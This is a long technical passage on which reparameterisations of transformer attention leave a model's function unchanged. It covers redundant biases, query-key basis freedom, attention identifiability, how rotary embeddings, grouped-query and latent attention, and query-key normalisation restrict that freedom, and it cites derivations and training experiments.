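A key bias is a shared vector of this kind, so a model can do without it, as Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür show in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023). Morrow checked this by training small GPT-style models on Shakespeare's text with several optimisers. In every case, the gradient of the key bias was numerically zero, while the query bias had small but nonzero gradients. Adding a vector $b$ to every query does affect attention, because it adds $b \cdot k_j$ to the score of token $j$, which favours some tokens over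 others.

Adding a vector $c$ to every value changes the head's result from $r_i$ to $r_i + c$, because the attention weights in a row sum to one. The head's output therefore gains the constant $W_O c$ at every position, whatever the text. If the layer also has an output bias, that bias can absorb the constants from all the heads, so Morrow counts the value biases as redundant. Namazifar and colleagues find the value bias more important than the query bias. The two claims are compatible, because the layer may well need a constant output, but the output bias can supply it without a value bias.

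### How much freedom there is

$M$ and $N$ have $d_\text{head}^2$ entries each, so every head has $2 d_\text{head}^2$ directions in which its weights can move without changing the function. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 12 heads, each with 64 coordinates, which gives

$$12 \times 12 \times 2 \times 64^2 = 1{,}179{,}648.$$

This matches the count by Wang and Wang, who report over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. That is about one percent of the model's parameters and one twenty-fourth of the weights in its attention layers.

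van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, gives 1,473,409 for GPT-2. The difference of 293,761 comes from rotating the residual stream, which he counts as well. For a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters he gets 201 million, but his formula allows any invertible $M$. LLaMA models use rotary encoding, so the true number is much lower.

The redundant dimensions correspond to coordinated changes to many entries of $W_K$ and $W_Q$ that leave the output unchanged. They are not particular weights that we could delete, because changing any one entry of $W_K$ alone does affect the output.

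Such changes are harmless during training too. In one run, Morrow paused every 200 steps and replaced each head's query and key weights with an equivalent pair of matrices with balanced sizes. The training loss was about the same as in an ordinary run. The replacement preserves the function exactly, so it could only have disturbed the optimiser's later steps.

### Removing the query weights

With so many redundant dimensions, a model might be able to do without one of the matrices. If a layer has a single head as wide as the residual stream and $W_Q$ is invertible, we can choose $M = W_Q^\top$, which turns $W_Q$ into the identity matrix and $W_K$ into $W_{QK}$.

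With several heads, $M$ is too small to remove the query weights. A GPT-2 head's query matrix has 64 rows and 768 columns. A suitable $M$ can turn one 64-by-64 block of it into the identity, but the other 704 columns still hold weights, now multiplied by $M$. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, call the freedom inside heads "far from sufficient" for removing the query weights and change the basis of the residual stream instead. In GPT-2, the query matrices of all 12 heads stack into one square matrix, again called $W_Q$, and $W_Q x$ becomes the new stream vector. Each head's query is then 64 of the stream's coordinates, and the key and value matrices absorb $W_Q^{-1}$.

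Every other part of the network that uses the stream has to adapt, which requires that $W_Q$ be invertible and that the model have no normalisation layers, because normalisation layers would allow only rotations of the stream. Each layer also has its own $W_Q$ and would need its own basis for the stream, but the skip connections carry the stream from layer to layer unchanged. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that one can still remove the query weights of any single layer. Their proofs for removing them from all layers require either that the MLP layers have no skip connections, so that each MLP can write its output in the next layer's basis, or that all layers share the same weights.

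They then trained GPT-2-style models with normalisation and all the usual skip connections, which the theorems don't cover. Each model was trained on about 29.5 billion tokens of web text.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 124 million | 2.944 |
| Standard, smaller MLPs | 117 million | 2.955 |
| Standard, narrower residual stream | 118 million | 2.956 |
| No query weights | 117 million | 2.944 |
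| No query weights, larger MLPs | 124 million | 2.929 |

The model without query weights matched the full model, and did better when the saved parameters went into its MLP layers. The differences are small and seem to come from one run per model. Some of the gain may also come from tuning, because the models without query weights had halved attention scores and peak learning rates about three to four times the standard rate, which the ordinary models kept.

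The theorems don't apply to these models, so the experiment doesn't show that a given trained GPT-2 has an exact equivalent without query weights. It does suggest that training finds equally good solutions without them. In a model without query weights, we can't change the query coordinates without also changing the residual stream, so the arbitrary choice of coordinates is now in the stream rather than inside the head.

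### Different patterns, same output

All of these changes leave the attention pattern unchanged, and the pattern is canonical by the theorem of Tran and colleagues. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that attention weights are "not identifiable" on long inputs, but that result and the theorem are about different things.

Suppose a head's values have a single coordinate, and the head reads three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2. The attention weights $(0.25, 0.5, 0.25)$ and $(0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$ both give an average of 1, so someone who saw only the tokens' values and the head's output couldn't tell which weights the head had used.

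In general, a head's output at one position is a weighted sum of the vectors $W_{OV} x_j$, which all lie in a space of at most $d_\text{head}$ dimensions. If the text is longer than that, the vectors are linearly dependent, and we can find changes $\delta_j$ to the weights with

$$\sum_j \delta_j\, W_{OV} x_j = 0.$$

The new weights must also sum to one, so the $\delta_j$ must sum to zero, which removes one more dimension. For a text of $n$ tokens, that leaves at least $n - d_\text{head} - 1$ independent directions in which a row of the pattern can change without changing the output. The weights must also stay positive. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps every weight positive. With 128 tokens and 64 coordinates, every row has at least 63 such directions.

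This holds for one input at a time. A change $\delta$ to the attention pattern that cancels on one text will generally not cancel on another, and changing the model's parameters so that the head produced the new pattern on every text would change the function the model computes. The pattern is therefore a property of the model, but on a long text much of it may have no effect on the output. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the output of a head with 128 coordinates depends on at most 128 combinations of the 10,000 attention weights in a row.

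Brunner and colleagues therefore propose "effective attention", the pattern minus the part that cancels. It depends on the values only through $W_{OV} x_j$, so $N$ doesn't affect it. They computed it for BERT, an early language model whose heads have 64 coordinates. Effective attention was identical to the raw pattern on texts of up to 64 tokens, and the two grew less similar as texts got longer. In BERT's middle layers, heads put a lot of raw attention on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. This peak disappeared in the effective attention, which supports an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the separator when they have no function to perform.

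Effective attention weights can be negative, so they no longer describe how a head divides its attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers an alternative projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that an alternative pattern should count only if the head could have produced it. A head's table of scores has rank at most $d_\text{head}$, which rules out many patterns. They constructed 1,000 random alternative patterns for each of a set of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and all of the patterns would have needed scores of a higher rank than the head's 64 coordinates allow. Testing random patterns can't rule out special ones that the head could produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the pattern may still not be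 unique. Their objection concerns only which patterns the head could have produced, and the part of the pattern that cancels has no effect on the output either way.

They also tested a layer that gives each head values as wide as the residual stream, 512 coordinates instead of 64, and adds the heads' results together. On the film reviews, this made the pattern unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With the usual 64-coordinate keys, the wider layer was more accurate than the ordinary one on all ten classification datasets they tried, though it also had more parameters.

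## How rotary position embeddings fix planes in queries and keys

A change of basis in the queries can be cancelled by a matching change in the keys because the dot product multiplies the two vectors directly. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which insert a rotation between the two vectors that depends on how far apart the tokens are. With this rotation in place, most changes of basis no longer cancel.

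### From positions to rotations

RoPE divides a head's query and key coordinates into pairs, so a head of width 128 has 64 of them. Each pair spans a plane, and plane $a$ has its own frequency in radians per token, usually

$$\varphi_a = b^{-2(a-1)/d_\text{head}},$$

where the base $b$ was originally 10,000. The first plane turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and the last by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian.

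Before it computes any scores, the layer rotates the query at position $i$ by the angle $i\varphi_a$ in every plane $a$, and the key at position $j$ by $j\varphi_a$. Let $R_i$ be the matrix that carries out all the rotations for position $i$. Turning back by $i$ steps and forward by $j$ steps is the same as turning by the difference, so

$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_i^\top R_j\, k_j = q_i^\top R_\tau k_j, \qquad \tau = j - i.$$

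The score depends on the positions only through the offset $\tau$, which is negative for earlier tokens.

A head with four coordinates has two planes, and the formula gives them frequencies 1 and 0.01:

$$R_\tau = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\tau & -\sin\tau & 0 & 0 \\ \sin\tau & \cos\tau & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \cos 0.01\tau & -\sin 0.01\tau \\ 0 & 0 & \sin 0.01\tau & \cos 0.01\tau \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out $q^\top R_\tau k$ gives

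$$(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2)\cos\tau + (q_2k_1 - q_1k_2)\sin\tau + (q_3k_3 + q_4k_4)\cos 0.01\tau + (q_4k_3 - q_3k_4)\sin 0.01\tau.$$

The content of the two tokens determines the bracketed coefficients, and the offset $\tau$ between them determines the sines and cosines. If the query and the key are both $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, the score is $\cos\tau + \cos 0.01\tau$.

| Tokens back | Fast plane | Slow plane | Score |
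|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| 314 | 0.99 | −1.00 | −0.01 |

The fast plane separates neighbouring tokens but repeats about every six tokens. The slow plane takes 628 tokens to repeat and barely separates neighbours.

According to Su and colleagues, one advantage of RoPE is that the dependency between tokens decays with distance. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this holds only under special assumptions, such as queries and keys that are aligned before rotation. For random Gaussian queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. For any query and any chosen distance, there is also a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance.

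Implementations differ in which coordinates they pair. Some pair neighbours, while others pair coordinate $i$ of the first half of the head with coordinate $i$ of the second half, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. With the second scheme, in a head of width 128, coordinate 1 shares a plane with coordinate 65, and coordinates 1 and 2 turn at different speeds. An analyst therefore has to check the code before grouping coordinates into planes.

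### Which transforms still cancel

Multiply a head's keys by an invertible matrix $M$ and its queries by $M^{-\top}$, as before. The score becomes $q^\top M^{-1} R_\tau M k$, which equals the old score for all queries and keys only if

$$R_\tau M = M R_\tau$$

for every offset. Since $R_\tau$ is $R_1$ applied $\tau$ times, it is enough to check $\tau = 1$.

Cut $M$ into two-by-two blocks, where the block $M_{ab}$ carries plane $b$ into plane $a$, and write $\rho(\varphi)$ for the rotation of a plane by the angle $\varphi$. The condition for each block is $\rho(\varphi_a) M_{ab} = M_{ab}\, \rho(\varphi_b)$. It must also hold for the reverse rotations, $\rho(-\varphi_a) M_{ab} = M_{ab}\, \rho(-\varphi_b)$. A rotation and its reverse add up to $2\cos\varphi$ times the identity matrix, so adding the two equations gives

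$$2\cos\varphi_a\, M_{ab} = 2\cos\varphi_b\, M_{ab}.$$

RoPE's frequencies all differ and lie between 0 and 1, so their cosines differ too. Every block of $M$ that links two different planes must therefore be zero, so $M$ cannot mix or swap planes.

The blocks on the diagonal have to commute with a rotation of their own plane. Writing out the four entries shows that such a block has the form

$$M_{aa} = \begin{pmatrix} c & -s \\ s & c \end{pmatrix},$$

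which rotates the plane by some angle and scales it evenly in all directions. If we read the two coordinates of a plane as the real and imaginary parts of one complex number, this is multiplication by the nonzero complex number $c + is$. The queries turn by the same angle as the keys and shrink by the factor by which the keys grow.

Shears fail the test. The shear in the earlier example turned the query $(1, 2)$ into $(1, 1)$ and the key $(3, 1)$ into $(4, 1)$ and kept their score at 5. In a plane with frequency 1, both pairs still score 5 when the tokens are at the same position. If the key is one token back, the original pair scores −1.51 and the sheared pair scores 0.18.

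Each plane contributes two free numbers, an angle and a scale. A head of width 128 therefore has 128 free dimensions in its query-key space, where a head without RoPE has $128^2 = 16{,}384$. Wang and Wang (2026) give the same reduction, from $d_\text{head}^2$ to $d_\text{head}$, in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*. This reduction also corrects van Nierop's count of redundant dimensions in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, each 128 wide. The total falls from 201 million to about 118 million, nearly all of it from the values and the residual stream.

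### The uniqueness theorem with rotation

The derivation shows which matrices $M$ cancel, but two sets of weights might produce the same outputs without being related by such an $M$. A theorem Tran and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 rules this out. Its rank condition is the same as for plain heads, but the condition that heads differ now applies to the score matrices $W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$, which must be nonzero at every offset and differ from every other head's at one or more offsets. The conclusion is also the same, except that the only transforms allowed on a head's queries and keys multiply each plane by a nonzero complex number. Wang and Wang derive the same set of allowed transforms in a different way.

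At offset zero, the query and the key come from the same token $x$, so the score is $x^\top A x$ with $A = W_Q^\top W_K$. Adding an antisymmetric matrix to $A$ doesn't change this score, so scores at offset zero can determine at most the symmetric part of $A$. The proof uses the other offsets to recover the rest.

RoPE layers represent a class of functions with more dimensions than plain layers do, because the same number of weights has fewer redundant directions. Tran and colleagues conclude that the class is strictly larger, and offer this as a reason for RoPE's popularity. However, neither class contains the other. For example, a plain head that matches content regardless of distance has no exact counterpart in a layer where RoPE rotates every plane.

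### What stays the same in each plane

Rotary embeddings fix both the planes and their labels. We can permute heads or ReLU neurons, but no symmetry moves a plane to another frequency, so plane 10 of a head corresponds to plane 10 in every equivalent set of weights. The two axes inside a plane remain arbitrary because we can rotate them by any angle, so a single key coordinate has no meaning by itself.

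Within one plane, the angle between two tokens' keys and the ratio of their lengths are now canonical, but comparisons across planes are not. We can make the keys ten times longer and the queries ten times shorter in one plane without changing the attention scores, and that plane then dominates any cosine similarity between whole keys. This rescaling preserves the product of the query's length and the key's length within a plane.

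RoPE also removes the freedom to shift all keys by a common vector $b$ without changing the attention weights. The shift adds the term $q_i^\top R_\tau b$ to the score, and because this term varies with the key's position, the softmax no longer cancels it. A key bias, which is redundant in a head without RoPE, can therefore create a preference for certain distances in a rotary head.

RoPE doesn't rotate values, so their basis remains arbitrary. *RoVE* (2026) proposes a variant that rotates them too, replacing the single value-output matrix $W_O W_V$ with $W_O R_\tau W_V$. The commutation argument would then also apply to values, so they would have fixed planes.

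In their method for low-precision storage, Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, use the free rotations of a head's values to spread out extreme coordinates, or outliers. For queries and keys, the rotations that commute with RoPE leave one angle per plane, which they call "too few parameters to meaningfully suppress outliers". A head of width 128 has 64 such angles, against 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation. The geometry is discouraging too. Turning a plane can share a large number between two coordinates and so shrink it by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$, while a rotation of all 128 coordinates could shrink it by up to $\sqrt{128}$, about 11. Bento and Seabra therefore left queries and keys as they were. (They excluded rescaling because weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, changes under it.)

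### One query-key matrix for every offset

With RoPE, the query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ gives a head's scores only at offset zero, and the shear example shows that two heads can share it and still attend differently. In its place the head has a family of matrices:

$$W_{QK}(\tau) = W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K = \sum_a \left[ \cos(\varphi_a\tau)\, S_a + \sin(\varphi_a\tau)\, T_a \right].$$

Let $W_Q^{(a)}$ and $W_K^{(a)}$ be the two rows of each matrix that belong to plane $a$, and let $J$ be the rotation by 90 degrees. Then

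$$S_a = W_Q^{(a)\top} W_K^{(a)}, \qquad T_a = W_Q^{(a)\top} J\, W_K^{(a)}.$$

Both are matrices on the residual stream with rank at most two. The remaining freedom changes neither, because rotations within a plane commute with $J$ and the scales cancel. For each plane, these two fixed matrices describe which content matches which, and the plane's frequency determines how the balance between them shifts with distance. The plane is the natural unit for studying how a head combines content with position, because separate coordinates depend on the choice of axes and grouping planes together would hide their different frequencies.

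Many existing tools are designed for one query-key matrix per head. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, keep a single matrix by applying the rotation to the residual vectors instead. When the weight matrices have full rank, we can find an adjusted residual vector $\tilde x_i$ with $W_Q \tilde x_i = R_i W_Q x_i$, and do the same on the key side. The score is then $\tilde x_i^\top W_{QK}\, \tilde x_j$, with the same matrix at every offset. This let them trace circuits in the RoPE models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B with the method they used for GPT-2, including a singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$. However, the directions they find apply to the adjusted vectors, which differ from the residual stream in a way that depends on the head and the position.

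### Partial rotation and layers without it

Many models rotate only some of each head's coordinates. An unrotated coordinate behaves like one with frequency zero, so the commutation argument still applies. *AdaRoPE* (2026) likewise describes partial RoPE and the absence of positional encoding as cases where some or all frequencies are zero. All unrotated coordinates have the same cosine, $\cos 0 = 1$, so the blocks that link them can be nonzero and any invertible transform among them cancels. The blocks between unrotated and rotated coordinates must still be zero. A head with $u$ unrotated coordinates therefore has $u^2 + (d_\text{head} - u)$ free dimensions in its query-key space.

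*Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (Khan, Gummadi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the share of dimensions that different models rotate. For a head of width 128, these shares give the following freedom.

| Share rotated | Models with this share | Free query-key dimensions at width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | LLaMA series, most Qwen models | 128 |
| 50% | Nemotron-4-340B, GLM-4.5 | 4,160 |
| 25% | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Qwen3-Next | 9,248 |
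| None | selected layers of some recent models | 16,384 |

The unrotated coordinates add a constant matrix to the family $W_{QK}(\tau)$, and that part of the head can be analyzed like a plain head. In a layer without any positional encoding, each head has a single query-key matrix, and its query-key coordinates are arbitrary. Some models mix layers with and without RoPE, so the right unit of analysis can change from one layer to the next.

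The fraction of coordinates rotated seems to matter little for quality above a low threshold. Khan and colleagues trained models with one and eight billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, rotating anywhere from none to all of each head's coordinates. Runs that rotated 10% or more ended with nearly the same loss. Rotating only two coordinates per head, or none, gave a higher loss, and two of the runs without rotation broke down during training. At the longest training length, 8,192 tokens, the 10% run began to fall slightly behind. Designers can therefore leave most query-key coordinates unrotated with little effect on quality, so an analyst can't assume that a model that uses RoPE has fixed planes across all of them.

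### Which frequencies trained heads use

The architecture fixes the planes but not how much each contributes to the scores. A plane's contribution can be no larger than the product of the query's and key's lengths in that plane. Barbero and colleagues measured these lengths in Gemma 7B, which has 16 heads per layer and 128 planes per head, and averaged them over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, the slow planes had by far the largest lengths. Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern, which suggests that the rotation causes it. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with these findings.

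A few heads did the opposite. In Gemma's first layer, two heads relied on the fastest planes. One attended to the current token and the other to the previous token, whatever the words were. Barbero and colleagues explain how RoPE makes this possible. Give every token the same key $k$ and the same query $R_{-1}k$. The score at offset $\tau$ is then

$$\sum_a |k^{(a)}|^2 \cos\big((\tau + 1)\varphi_a\big),$$

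where $|k^{(a)}|$ is the key's length in plane $a$. It peaks at $\tau = -1$, the previous token, and falls off sharply if the key's length lies in fast planes. A head without positional encoding can't produce this pattern, because in a text that repeats one token all its scores are equal. Gemma's heads came close to the construction.

One head can also use different planes for different purposes. Another Gemma head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the token that marks the start of the text. Its fast planes are active when it attends to an apostrophe, and Barbero and colleagues believe that a band of slow planes produces the default attention to the start token.

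They suspect that slow planes in general carry meaning, since their contribution hardly changes with distance. To test this, they trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models without rotating the slowest quarter of the planes. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4.441 on the Wiki dataset, against 4.463 with full RoPE and 4.859 without any rotation. On a second dataset, partial and full rotation performed almost equally. Stopping the fastest quarter instead gave 4.459 on Wiki, so the test is only weak evidence that slow and fast planes differ. It does show that the model predicts no worse when its slowest planes don't rotate.

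Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, dispute the view that slow planes carry meaning. A slow plane still changes the score with distance, but over longer ranges, and they argue that training picks frequencies to match the distances that matter in the data. They measure a plane's energy, the average of the squared query length times the squared key length. Energy is canonical, unlike the length of the queries or keys alone, because rescaling lengthens one and shortens the other by the same factor. For the same reason, large lengths in both at once, as in Gemma, can't be an artefact of rescaling. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, energy was spread almost evenly over the planes at random initialisation and concentrated in slow planes after training, with similar profiles for general instructions and school mathematics. Energy can still overstate a slow plane's effect. If all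 keys are similar in that plane, the plane adds nearly the same amount to every score in a row, and the softmax cancels most of it.

To vary distance alone, Wu and colleagues generated sequences of blocks, where the noisy tokens in each block share a hidden value. They trained small two-layer models to retrieve the token 16 places back, with blocks of 32 to 2,048 tokens. The average frequency the models used fell as the blocks grew, staying close to $3.02$ divided by the block length. Their theory predicts $\pi$ divided by the length, which is the highest frequency that doesn't pass half a turn within a block. Models trained on longer mathematics problems also shifted towards slower planes.

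In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) made the frequencies learnable and found evidence that slow planes can serve either to match content or to encode position. Their models had 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters and shared one set of 32 frequencies across all heads. Training left the fast planes near their usual frequencies and pushed the slow ones towards zero, as one would expect if the model uses them to match content at any distance. But one slow plane came to dominate the attention scores with an almost purely positional contribution that penalises distant tokens. Its wavelength was about 2.2 times the training length in every run compared, so half a turn spans slightly more than the whole training text. This is close to Wu and colleagues' prediction for dependencies of that width. Models with fixed frequencies spread their positional contributions over several planes.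 An analyst therefore can't tell from a slow plane's frequency alone which purpose it serves.

Interventions give more direct evidence that frequency limits what a head can do. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) controlled a one-head model's accuracy on purely positional and purely content-based tasks by choosing which frequencies it could use. With access to low frequencies, heads could do well on content tasks. When Wu and colleagues halved all the frequencies of a small trained model on a text twice the training length, its attention moved from a fixed distance to roughly the middle of the text. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) argues that rotation can leave some of a head's dimensions little used in long-distance retrieval.

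### Planes that barely turn

The concentration in slow planes makes it harder to say what the theorem means in practice. *CoPE* (2026) notes that the slowest planes never complete a turn during training. With a base of 10,000, heads of width 128 and training texts of 4,096 tokens, 18 of the 64 planes never do. Llama 3 uses a higher base of 500,000, so the eight slowest planes in a head of width 128 turn by less than a tenth of a radian over 8,192 tokens.

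Mixing those eight planes breaks the commutation condition, so it changes the function, but on a text of that length it changes the scores only slightly. Their 16 coordinates can therefore be mixed almost as freely as those of a head without rotation. On short texts, an analyst should treat the slowest planes as one shared space, even though the theorem separates them. Over 128,000 tokens, the fastest of the eight would turn by about 1.3 radians, and mixing it with the others would change the scores noticeably. Karypis and colleagues report a related finding by Oka and colleagues (2026), who stopped rotating the slowest planes in trained models and lost little performance.

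## How shared keys, normalised queries and gates change what is fixed

Many recent models change the attention layer beyond adding RoPE. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which several heads share one key, a normalisation step rescales queries and keys before the dot product, and a learned gate multiplies each coordinate of a head's result. Each change affects which matrices $M$ (for queries and keys) and $N$ (for values) still cancel.

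### Grouped-query attention

A language model that generates text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. Grouped-query attention shrinks this cache by giving a group of query heads a single key head and a single value head. Head $h$ in group $g$ computes

$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{q^h_i \cdot k^g_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}, \qquad \text{output}^h_i = W_O^h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, v^g_j.$$

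Every head keeps its own queries, softmax and output matrix. If we change the coordinates of the shared key, all the heads that read it have to compensate in the same way:

$$W_K^g \to M_g W_K^g, \qquad W_Q^h \to M_g^{-\top} W_Q^h \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } g.$$

The group's values likewise have one $N_g$. Morrow derives the query-key rule and applies it to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose layers have 64 heads of width 128 in eight groups. Sharing keys cuts a layer's free query-key dimensions from 1,048,576 to 131,072, and RoPE, which the model also uses, cuts them to 1,024. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves the same reduction for rotations of queries and keys. Bento and Seabra use one rotation per shared value head.

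The division into groups is also canonical, at least for general weights. This is derived from the uniqueness theorem and is not a published result. The theorem fixes each head's $W_{QK}$, from which we can recover the residual stream directions that the head's keys depend on. Heads in the same group share these directions, while heads in different groups normally don't. We can therefore renumber the heads within a group or swap whole groups of equal size, but can't move a head from one group to another.

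Sharing keys also makes some comparisons between heads meaningful. If two heads share a key and one head's query is always twice the other's, this relation holds under every permitted change of coordinates. With separate keys, we could transform one head's queries without changing the other's.

To compare two shared keys, an analyst has to consider the queries of all the heads that read them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss KeyDiff, a method that uses cosine similarity between keys to decide which ones to delete from the cache. Because equivalent weights can give different cosines, KeyDiff can delete different tokens from two copies of the same model. They propose a distance that depends on the queries as well. If $\delta$ is the difference between two keys, the squared distance is

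$$\delta^\top\, \Omega\, \delta,$$

where $\Omega$ is the average of $qq^\top$ over the queries. This is the mean squared change in a score when one key replaces the other, and $M$ cancels from it. In a grouped layer, the average should cover every head in the group. Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues (2026), in *WUSH-KV*, sum over the group in this way when they choose coordinates for storing keys at low precision.

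Grouped-query attention is common in current open models. Trinity Large uses it, and *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 query heads and eight key-value heads. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists K2-Horizon, a 375-billion-parameter model released in September 2026, as using it too.

### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek-V2 introduced a different way to save memory in 2024. Multi-head latent attention compresses each token into one short vector, the latent, from which every head computes its own keys and values:

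$$c_j = W_D x_j, \qquad k^h_j = U_K^h c_j, \qquad v^h_j = U_V^h c_j.$$

The model caches only $c_j$. Since $q \cdot U_K^h c_j = (U_K^{h\top} q) \cdot c_j$, it can apply $U_K^{h\top}$ to the current query once instead of computing a key for every past token. According to *QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the latent in a layer as wide as DeepSeek-V3's has 512 coordinates and each head's key has 128.

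Each head has its own $U_K^h$ and $U_V^h$, so each keeps its own $M$ and $N$. The formulas also allow a change of basis in the latent, by any invertible matrix $L$:

$$W_D \to L W_D, \qquad U_K^h \to U_K^h L^{-1}, \qquad U_V^h \to U_V^h L^{-1}.$$

This adds $512^2 = 262{,}144$ free dimensions, the same number as $M$ contributes across 16 heads. A single coordinate of the latent therefore has no meaning, even though every head in the layer reads it. The subspace of the residual stream that $W_D$ reads is canonical, as are linear relations between latents. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), an interpretability study of this design, compares how well classifiers can read information from the latent and from the full residual stream. The choice of $L$ doesn't affect a comparison of linear classifiers as long as their training doesn't penalise large weights.

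Some models normalise a latent by dividing it by its root mean square before the heads read it. Then $L$ must change all lengths by the same factor, so it can only be a rotation or reflection, perhaps with an overall scaling that the normalisation removes. A learned gain on each coordinate doesn't restrict $L$ any further, because the matrices that read the latent can absorb the gains. These results about $L$ are derived from the formulas.

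RoPE doesn't fit this scheme directly. It would put a rotation that depends on distance between the query and $U_K^h$, so the model could no longer apply $U_K^h$ to the query once for all tokens. Multi-head latent attention therefore adds a separate rotary part to the score:

$$s^h_{ij} \propto q^{h,\text{content}}_i \cdot k^{h,\text{content}}_j + q^{h,\text{rot}}_i \cdot R_\tau\, k^{\text{rot}}_j.$$

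All heads share the rotary key, which in the DeepSeek-V3-width layer has 64 coordinates, grouped into 32 planes. By the commutation argument for RoPE, each plane has only one free angle and one free scale for the whole layer, and no transform can mix the planes with the content coordinates. An analyst can thus treat the content part as a plain head and the rotary part as a set of planes.

*GLM-5* (2026) reports using this design in a 744-billion-parameter model, which also computes its queries by up-projecting a smaller vector that has its own arbitrary basis. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses latent attention with an output gate in one of every four layers. The other three use linear attention, which has no softmax.

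### Query-key normalisation

During training, attention scores can grow until the softmax saturates. Query-key normalisation prevents this by dividing each query and key by its root mean square. Most implementations then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), Qwen3 replaced the query, key and value biases of Qwen2 with this normalisation, and OLMo 2 also added it. Trinity Large and ZGCM-1 use it too.

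Leave the gains out at first. Up to a constant, the score is then the cosine of the angle between query and key:

$$\hat q \cdot \hat k = d_\text{head}\, \frac{q \cdot k}{|q|\,|k|}.$$

Transforming the keys by $M$ and the queries by $M^{-\top}$ preserves the numerator but changes the denominator from $|q|\,|k|$ to $|M^{-\top} q|\,|Mk|$. The two denominators are equal for all queries and keys only if $M$ scales the length of every key by the same factor. So $M$ must be a rotation or a reflection, apart from an overall scaling, which the normalisation cancels.

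Without normalisation, the earlier shear kept the scores of the keys $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$ with the query $(1, 2)$ at 5. With normalisation, it changes them from 1.41 each to 1.71 and 1.96. So two heads with the same $W_{QK}$ can now attend differently, and an analyst needs $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately to predict a head's pattern. The function a head computes now also determines the cosine similarity of two keys, at least before the gains and when no shared vector can be added to all keys. Normalising only the keys restricts $M$ in the same way. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) describes a method called QUEST that does this.

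Now add the gains $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$. The score becomes

$$\hat q \cdot \hat k = \frac{d_\text{head}}{|q|\,|k|} \sum_c p_c\, q_c k_c, \qquad p_c = \gamma_{q,c}\, \gamma_{k,c}.$$

Let $P$ be the diagonal matrix of the products $p_c$. A rotation or reflection $O$ of both queries and keys preserves all scores only if $O^\top P O = P$, or $PO = OP$. For the entry in row $a$ and column $b$, this means

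$$(p_a - p_b)\, O_{ab} = 0.$$

If the products all differ, every off-diagonal entry of $O$ is zero, and each diagonal entry is $1$ or $-1$. The only remaining freedom is to flip the sign of a coordinate in both the queries and the keys. For positive gains, letting queries and keys rotate differently allows no further changes, because the singular value decomposition of $P$ is unique up to such flips.

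Suppose a head has two coordinates, with products $p_c$ of 2 and 0.5. If a query and a key are both unit vectors along the first axis, their weighted sum is 2. Rotating both by 45 degrees lowers the sum to 1.25, although the angle between them is still zero. The gains therefore distinguish single coordinates, which neither the dot product nor RoPE does. If we can change the gains along with the other weights, we can also renumber the coordinates, but sorting them by the size of $p_c$ recovers a fixed order. Han and colleagues note that heads in common implementations share the gains, so any renumbering must be the same in every head.

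This argument, like the one without gains, is a derivation. The closest published result is from Chen and colleagues, who treat normalisation and RoPE together. RoPE acts after the gains, so a transform has to pass through both. RoPE allows only a rotation and a scale in each plane, and normalisation removes the freedom to scale planes differently. The rotation must then commute with the gains of the plane's two coordinates. If these gains differ, only rotations by 0 and 180 degrees work, which leaves one sign flip per plane, applied to both coordinates.

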